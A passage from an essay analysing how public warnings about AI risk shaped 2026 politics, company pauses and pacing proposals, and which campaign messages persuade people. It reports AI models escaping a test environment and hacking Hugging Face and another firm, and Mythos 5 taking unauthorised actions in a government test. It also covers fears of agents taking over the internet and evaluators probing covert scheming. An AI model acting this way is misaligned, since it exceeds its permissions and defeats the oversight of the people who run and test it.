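This anger gave many people a reason to share an attack on AI companies, whether or not they feared extinction. The timing also fits, since Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and Coxon resigned seven months later. But the incident with OpenAI's models and months of further progress in AI also came between the two resignations, and we can't tell from one post which of these mattered most.

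Chance may have played a large part as well. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim they hear often seems more plausible. They become more willing to repeat it, and then other people hear it more often too. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this process an *availability cascade*. In a related process, an *information cascade*, people copy one another because they assume that so many others must know something. Each new person has good reason to trust the crowd over their own judgement, even though a crowd of people copying one another knows no more than the first few did.

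A small accident, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour, can start either kind of cascade, so two nearly identical warnings can spread very differently. Cascades can spread false claims as readily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was right, or that Sharma was less so. It also doesn't show that 100 million people came to agree with him. If repetition had changed many minds about AI in general, Quinnipiac's repeated question would probably have shown some increase three weeks later, but it showed none.

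### From opinion to action

The data-centre backlash shows that people acting on a worry about AI can hold up construction. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new construction. *The Coming AI Backlash* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on new data centres until strong regulations are in place.

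Fear of extinction has no comparable record, and Trippenbach and colleagues observe that messages about it have not produced sustained mobilisation. One likely reason is that superintelligence has no planning hearing where people can object, as a data centre does. A data centre also has an address and affects electricity bills, and a few hundred determined residents can stop it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

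Opposition to data centres depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them without any AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing them if their AI systems had to meet safety standards and other requirements. Many opponents might therefore accept more construction in return for regulation, which would make AI safer without necessarily slowing its development.

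Worried people have also kept using AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using it more even as their views of it grew more negative. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it, almost the same share as in the whole population.

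## From public alarm to slower development

Public fear of AI can slow its development only by influencing someone who controls a training run. In a democracy, this usually requires voters to care enough to press politicians for limits, politicians to pass a law over the industry's objections, and the law to cover the work that makes models more capable. Company heads can slow down voluntarily without most of these steps, but then they have to worry about rivals and investors.

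### What the first warnings achieved

No frontier company paused after the pause letter of March 2023, and by the end of 2025 Congress had passed no law on the pace of AI. California came closer in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky.

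A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires large developers in California to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't give anyone the power to block a model's release.

Inside the companies, worries about catastrophe led to written promises. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. OpenAI adopted a comparable document, its Preparedness Framework.

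Anthropic is the AI company most closely associated with warnings. On 24 February 2026, three years after the pause letter, it substantially rewrote its policy and loosened its own rules. Its main justification was that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. This is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt who doesn't trust the other hunter.

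### The summer of 2026

In June, Anthropic then argued that developers should build a verifiable mechanism for slowing or temporarily pausing AI together, in case systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no frontier company had explicitly called for a global pause mechanism before. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

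The US government was already holding back some models for its own reasons. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. Axios attributes the administration's new role as gatekeeper to Claude Mythos's skill at exploiting security flaws. Officials delayed these products over possible misuse and did not restrict training.

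On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and at least one other company.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people had signed it by that evening, and soon 1,224 had. They asked the US government to back international work on tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI development once AI does much of the work. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to.

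The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's company was missing.

Many insiders signed the letter partly because its requests were so modest. Mowshowitz admired the drafting, which let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Soares thought it was still "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. The vagueness that helped collect signatures also made it easy for companies to endorse the letter without changing anything. OpenAI and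 Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, so the letter was only partly a case of employees putting pressure on their employers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training that summer. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI was also holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

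*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. One was a commentator known as Roon, who had signed it as an OpenAI employee. He asked whether they were a "success story" for the letter, but added that next time the companies should act before anyone loses control of a model.

The companies gave other reasons for pausing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It says OpenAI stopped the riskiest uses of its models in research immediately after the incident, which was probably before the letter appeared. Anthropic paused after two incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during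 a British government test. The letter may have made the pauses easier to announce, but it probably was not their main cause.

### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

The argument soon moved from preparing for a slowdown to starting one. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. Constantin (*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, 2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI reported that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Coxon's resignation post spread the following week, and on 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier".

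Amodei still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thought current models were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet.

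Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already have supervisors who work alongside their staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
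3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step does not itself slow development, but it makes sense as a starting point because Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that firms can keep to a common pace more easily if they quickly learn when a rival has sped up.

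Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also embed evaluators. Musk supported a slowdown too, although his company had been absent from the July letter. Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

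Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to supply less, because customers then pay more or get a worse product. An agreement to improve models more slowly could look like such a deal, whatever the motive. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption covering safety talks, whereas Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

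The suit exposes a difficulty in using a warning to persuade companies to slow down together. Hassabis and Amodei had both favoured slowing down if their competitors did. The obvious next step would be for the companies to promise this to each other, but they can't safely do that without help from a government.

### Washington and the voters

President Trump dismissed fears about AI in September, but his administration later produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. OpenAI made commitments under the accord and on 16 November announced agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

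Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

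Mowshowitz thinks the assessments are valuable but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also found it worrying that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge. The episode is a useful test of Amodei's theory that good practices spread from one company to another, because OpenAI copied the promise within a day but delivered a weaker version two months later.

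Congress was slower. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already under consideration. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and federal law would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws.

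By 30 November, Amodei's public position was stricter on all three points. He wanted testing by government agencies or organisations they license, a government power to block dangerous models through an administrative process, and a federal law that mostly left states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him opposing any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. Anthropic may still negotiate for a weaker bill than the essay describes. But the change suggests that pressure from people who take the danger seriously can affect what a company asks for, even if it doesn't stop a training run.

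The November elections came between the two proposals. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blame on data centres. Transformer reported that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

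Politicians may now be less afraid of the industry's money. But a Congress that heard mostly about jobs, children and electricity could pass laws on those subjects and leave the training of frontier models alone. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. There is even disagreement about which companies the rules should cover. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that David Sacks objected to a training-computation threshold in Anthropic's proposals because he thought it could catch smaller developers. But Anthropic's framework would apply only to companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

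### The delays announced in November

In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the power to block models whose capabilities get ahead of their safeguards.

The speed limit is the most novel of these. A company that finishes a stronger model can immediately use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, which then arrives sooner and can help with the one after that. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model this way. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes for the law. Radar Digital adds that safety research with the new model can continue during the wait if Anthropic considers the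 model safe for internal use.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. The company had decided its security and alignment weren't yet good enough for the next generation, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

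Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the systems that detect misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads.

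| Company | What it did in 2026 | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and held its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents involving its own models |
| Anthropic | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
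| Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | A first step towards a legal speed limit |

One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pretraining delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose a company that announced a delay so publicly and used it as cover for racing. A third noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office. Evaluators with good access to Anthropic's plans and computing records could settle whether the delay was real, which is a good argument for embedding them.

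Even if the delay is entirely genuine, it may not achieve much. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it a substantial sacrifice in the competition, but how much it postpones danger is another question. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, tried to estimate this. He works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2040, and his figures are medians from the group's model:

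| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The last figure is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the later run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The legal waiting period slows development more because it applies to each new AI model, and each delayed model then contributes less to developing its successors. The estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the waiting period generously assumes the rule would apply to every small improvement.

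Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks Amodei's plan falls far short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

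Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. Voluntary delays and a domestic law might provide much of the time needed if alignment takes an extra year or two of work, but they would make little difference if it takes a decade.

### How fast AI was still improving

AI development was speeding up while these brakes were in place. In a November report on AI research skills, METR estimated that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In March 2025, AI could handle tasks of about an hour at that success rate. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

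At that rate, a six-week delay to the whole trend would make the tasks models can handle on any given day about 23% shorter. A delay of two or three days would shorten them by less than 2%.

METR also used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to help from AI. OpenAI's figures show a similar change. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. A standard measure of prediction error had fallen by about 0.022 a year since 2022. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

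Computing power was growing too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

The later figures make it implausible that the warnings of 2023 to 2025 had put AI on a slow path. But none of this evidence shows that the calls for a slowdown failed. Epoch's chip data end in mid-2026, before those calls, and Anthropic's next pretraining run hasn't started yet. The later figures might also have been higher without the summer pauses.

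Not every company had changed course, either. The day before Amodei's second essay, according to Constantin, his competitor Google DeepMind credited its Gemini model's latest leap in performance to self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted the law to limit.

### How much credit the warnings deserve

The Hugging Face incident was probably the main cause of OpenAI's summer pause. The company named it as a reason and acted at once, and any business whose software had broken into another company would have had to respond. But OpenAI also paused because Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework. That level existed because people had been thinking about catastrophic risks for years before any model came near it. Without that level, OpenAI might have secured its test environments and carried on with its largest run.

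Earlier warnings also seem to have influenced how people interpreted the incident. Nobody was hurt, and by Amodei's account the economic damage was minimal. The government's response to Mythos offers a rough comparison. Officials who worried about hacking restricted who could use the most capable models. Amodei, who also worried about losing control of AI, proposed to limit how quickly AI could help build its successors. Fear of hackers alone would hardly have led him to propose that. Executives can change their research plans more easily than officials can, but the comparison suggests that the catastrophe narrative affected the kind of response as well as its strength.

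Faster progress made the same warnings more persuasive. The 2023 pause letter asked for something that Amodei rejected then and partly accepts now, and he says the technology changed his mind. The employees who signed the July letter were worried about AI taking over AI research, which had become much easier to imagine once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. When the evidence arrived, more people adopted the explanation that others had been giving for years.

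Data-centre politics probably influenced politicians more than the laboratories. Local opposition had delayed construction, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited it as a reason for slowing its training. The opposition's main effect on frontier development may come later, if companies don't have enough buildings for the chips they want to use or if the new Congress feels obliged to act.

Company interest is harder to separate from sincere concern. Nolan thought the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers to a more capable rival. A legal speed limit would also bind Anthropic's competitors, including any about to overtake it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the pretraining delay was announced. Radar Digital attributes part of the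 rise to a recovery in technology stocks and to Anthropic's inclusion in widely followed share indexes.

Some of the measures cost money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that securing its research caused costly delays. A company interested only in its image could have found something cheaper. But neither company gave up its place at the frontier, which is consistent with both cynical motives and those of a sincere company that fears being replaced by a careless one.

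Of the four things a warning might change, care increased most clearly in 2026. More people worked on safety, outsiders gained some access, and companies monitored their models more closely. The direct effect on capability gains was probably a delay of weeks, and the warnings caused only part of it. Mowshowitz argues that by competing to reach superintelligence so that it can set a good example, Anthropic pushes others both to race and to improve their safety. If he is right, a few weeks' delay at Anthropic has to be weighed against any speedup its presence at the frontier has caused elsewhere.

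## Choosing a public message

Anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly has to decide what to say in public and what to ask for. The main strategies have different audiences, and each could end up helping the race:

| Strategy | Message | Intended audience | How it could help the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the risk of extinction and ask for a halt | If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, so nobody should build it | Voters and governments | Ambitious readers may believe that AI will be powerful but not that it will kill them |
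| Lead with jobs, children or misuse | AI is already doing harm, or soon will | People who don't worry about superintelligence | New laws may deal with those harms and leave frontier training alone |
| Ask for pacing or specific rules | Test powerful models, report incidents and limit the speed of progress | Officials, companies and cautious voters | Companies may endorse the rules and build almost as fast as before |
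| Describe a good future with safe AI | AI could bring great benefits if we take time to make it safe | People who dislike alarming messages | The prize may seem larger |
| Speak privately to officials | Superintelligence may be near, and nobody can control it | Legislators and security advisers | They may start a national programme |
| Argue that AI is ordinary technology | AI will change the world slowly, as electricity did | Investors, journalists and officials | Safety may seem less urgent while commercial competition continues |

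Many campaigners combine several of these. People who fear extinction disagree most about whether to say so in public.

### Whether to say "extinction"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence and says plainly that the alternative is extinction. Other people who share this fear prefer to talk about lost jobs, AI-assisted terrorism or the water that data centres use. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, calls their approach "too clever by half" and makes four objections:

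1. It isn't honest, and people notice. Someone who argues about a problem they consider secondary will make arguments that don't quite add up, and listeners will think they are confused or hiding something.
2. It is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to a frank conversation about superintelligence than to a substitute such as deepfakes.
3. Solving the other problems won't prevent superintelligence.
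4. There may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to this one.

The argument about honesty applies well to people who hide what they believe. It applies less to someone who cares about job losses for their own sake, or who talks about jobs first and then about extinction.

Soares bases the claim about officials on his own meetings since mid-2023. At one dinner, people concerned about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out and might exist within three years. Officials who go to dinners about AI are probably more open to the subject than most, and they aren't typical voters. Kestin and Soares found that the Harvard lecture raised its audience's estimates of the danger, but those people had chosen to come.

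His third objection is the hardest to answer. In Uruguay, campaigners discovered that Google planned a data centre that would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google then went ahead with a smaller one that didn't use water for cooling. The campaigners won a worthwhile change, but a company can meet demands like theirs and still train any model it likes.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues argue for avoiding the word. They say that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They took these ideas from research on other subjects and admit that they have no direct evidence that people respond to AI this way.

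They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They think it had this effect because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, people may find extinction easier to take seriously once AI has done something alarming.

Their own plan is to build public pressure by drawing attention to everyday harms, and to use it to get independent audits, safety testing and liability laws, which would also help against catastrophe. They accept that politicians might stop at parental controls for chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who agrees with them, offers a British precedent. After Molly Russell died, a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to her death. The campaign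 that followed helped produce the Online Safety Act, which gave platforms much wider duties than the original complaint required. The founder concedes that the post's least proven claim is that such laws overlap with the control of frontier AI.

### What the message tests found

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Extinction had the lowest average score of the six themes. It came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the summary says that it did worst in every demographic group.

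This method ranks messages well because people can't rate them all highly. But it doesn't show how many people even the best message would persuade, and people may be wrong about what would persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages about climate change. When the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

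Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. It ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 British adults. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), which includes the lab's own summary, reports that environmental damage was the strongest argument for getting people to act and extinction the weakest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores:

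| Argument | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The strongest argument scored exactly 100, so the index is probably relative. If so, the extinction message's score of 14 doesn't mean that it moved 14% of its readers. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

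The lab's supporters may like this result. Manifund's fundraising appeal for the project, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. The lab registered its plan in advance and assigned the arguments at random, which limited its freedom to find what a funder might want. Two of the American test's four authors worked at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI.

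The two tests gave different results for jobs, partly because the American one didn't include the environment, but extinction came last in both. The founder's post describes the same pattern in the size of campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped one data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march.

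Neither test asked people how much they wanted to slow the training of frontier models. Someone who signs a petition because of a data centre's water use may have no view on that. Warning of extinction may be a poor way to recruit the most people, but it may still be necessary to explain why a halt in particular is justified.

### Using an incident to make the danger believable

A message can also start with everyday harms and end with catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened.

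The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's models escaping their test environment and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and recommends starting with present harms, moving to the story of the incident and then to future dangers, and ending with specific rules.

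This fits the Existential Risk Observatory's finding that awareness grew fastest in a period when AI systems escaped their developers' control. The Engagious result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The incident may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

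The focus groups also suggest which policies to ask for. Participants supported six proposed rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, and conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Similarly, 86% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. But nobody knows how to guarantee that such a switch would work on a superintelligent system. A company could satisfy most voters by installing a switch that works on today's models, then keep building more advanced ones.

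One of the six rules was stronger controls on AI chip exports, which appeals to people who worry about China but also repeats part of the race narrative. Some conservative men in the groups feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so a campaigner could answer their fear without promising to beat China. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a survey of 2,911 British adults, found that in discussions of Britain's control over its technology, talk of competition with China polarised people, while talk of dependence on the United States motivated them.

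Small changes in wording seem to matter much less than what the message is about. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles that described AI in either human or mechanical terms. For instance, one version said nobody understands how models "think", and the other said nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on questions such as whether people could lose control of AI. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, and their views changed substantially.

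One of those articles said AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". A reader could take that as a reason to stop AI or as a reason for their country to get it first. Hou and colleagues asked about control, responsibility, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The answers would not show whether the article had made anyone more eager to race.

The messenger may also matter little. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans and found that it made little difference whether the source was a scientist or a journalist. The trouble that company heads had with conservatives in the focus groups may therefore not extend to other messengers.

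### Fear and what people can do about it

Health campaigners have long used *fear appeals*, messages that describe a threat to make people act. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* explains one of the main theories of how these appeals work, the extended parallel process model. In this model, a frightening message makes people want to get rid of their fear. If they see a way to avert the threat, they take it. Otherwise, they may get rid of the fear by dismissing or resisting the message.

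*Misinformation lingers in memory* summarises two reviews of the evidence. The early review, by Witte and Allen, found that fear appeals could change behaviour, at least as long as people believed they could protect themselves. A comprehensive 2015 review by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were particularly effective at changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour under specific circumstances. Fear appeals also seem to work better when they recommend a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than one people have to keep doing.

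Critics cited in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* think that fear makes people defensive and works only in very rare cases. In one experiment, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, however, the frightening version didn't lead more people to get a tetanus vaccine. The 2024 climate megastudy by Vlasceanu and colleagues also found that a message's effect depended on which outcome was measured. Campaigners who want people to act should therefore be wary of tests that measured only beliefs.

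It is doubtful how far any of this applies to AI. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas a letter to a legislator protects nobody unless many other people write, the legislature acts and rival countries slow down too. A warning about AI has to persuade people that all three could happen, which is much harder than persuading them that a vaccine works. The climate comparison is closer, since one person's effort makes little difference there either.

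Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The lab assigned arguments at random, but not emotions, so angry people may already have been readier to act. But the finding makes sense if anger comes more easily when there is somebody to blame and something to demand from them.

The theory has a worrying implication for engineers and investors that nobody seems to have tested. Unlike most voters, they can respond to a frightening message by building AI themselves before somebody careless does. If a warning convinces them of the danger but offers no believable way to stop, building may look like the only useful thing to do. Altman's 2015 email to Musk proposing a rival to Google follows this reasoning closely.

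### Hopeful messages and calm ones

Hopeful messages avoid some of these problems, but they can weaken the case for limits. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI use, while negative messages raised support for regulation.

Grand promises also don't seem very persuasive. The optimistic script that Engagious tested, which made claims about health, longevity and food, met a good deal of disbelief. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy's guide to winning support for AI in Britain, tested messages on 2,004 adults in a randomised design. A fairly modest promise about the National Health Service, including shorter waiting times, did better than dramatic visions of a transformed society.

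A public message can sound hopeful without encouraging a race if it promises benefits that don't require superintelligence, such as shorter hospital waiting times. A promise that superintelligence will end disease gives a developer or a government more reason to want it first, and in the two-player game a larger prize could cancel out the effect of a greater danger.

Some people prefer an undramatic message. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades as people and institutions adapt to it. If governments believed this, they would have no reason to accept the main premise of the strong form of the race narrative, that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage.

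The weak form would still hold, because it does not depend on superintelligence. People who think AI is ordinary may also see little need for safety work that prepares for loss of control. Someone who privately expects superintelligence within a few years can't honestly use this message, for the same reason that Soares objects to talking about deepfakes instead.

### Talking to journalists and officials

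In *Talking publicly about AI risk*, Kulveit recommends explaining and answering questions instead of pressing for a particular policy, advice he developed while giving interviews in the Czech media. He talks about people losing control of the future and avoids lines like "your kids will die". A colleague compares the danger to becoming cows whose fate a farmer decides.

He likes to replace a difficult question with a smaller one that has the same answer. When an interviewer asked why people couldn't just shut a dangerous system down, he said that shutting down the New York Stock Exchange would be practically impossible because enough people would always defend it. He is also reluctant to describe one detailed catastrophe, since the listener will think of a way to prevent that one and feel reassured. He compares us to chimpanzees trying to imagine all the ways people could threaten them.

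When a famous expert says there is nothing to worry about, Kulveit looks for the comparison behind the expert's confidence. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had argued that people already manage to raise children and regulate corporations. Listeners don't need to know anything about machine learning to judge how well people do these things. Kulveit also turns down most interview requests. He would like to hear more from academics and from people at technology companies outside the race.

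"Losing control" is a good phrase for avoiding the race narrative because it describes a future in which the builder isn't in charge either. Some of his other comparisons are riskier. For example, he suggests that the public can understand advanced AI as an automated corporation the size of Google, which might appeal to investors. He acknowledges that the effect of his interviews is "obviously hard to evaluate".

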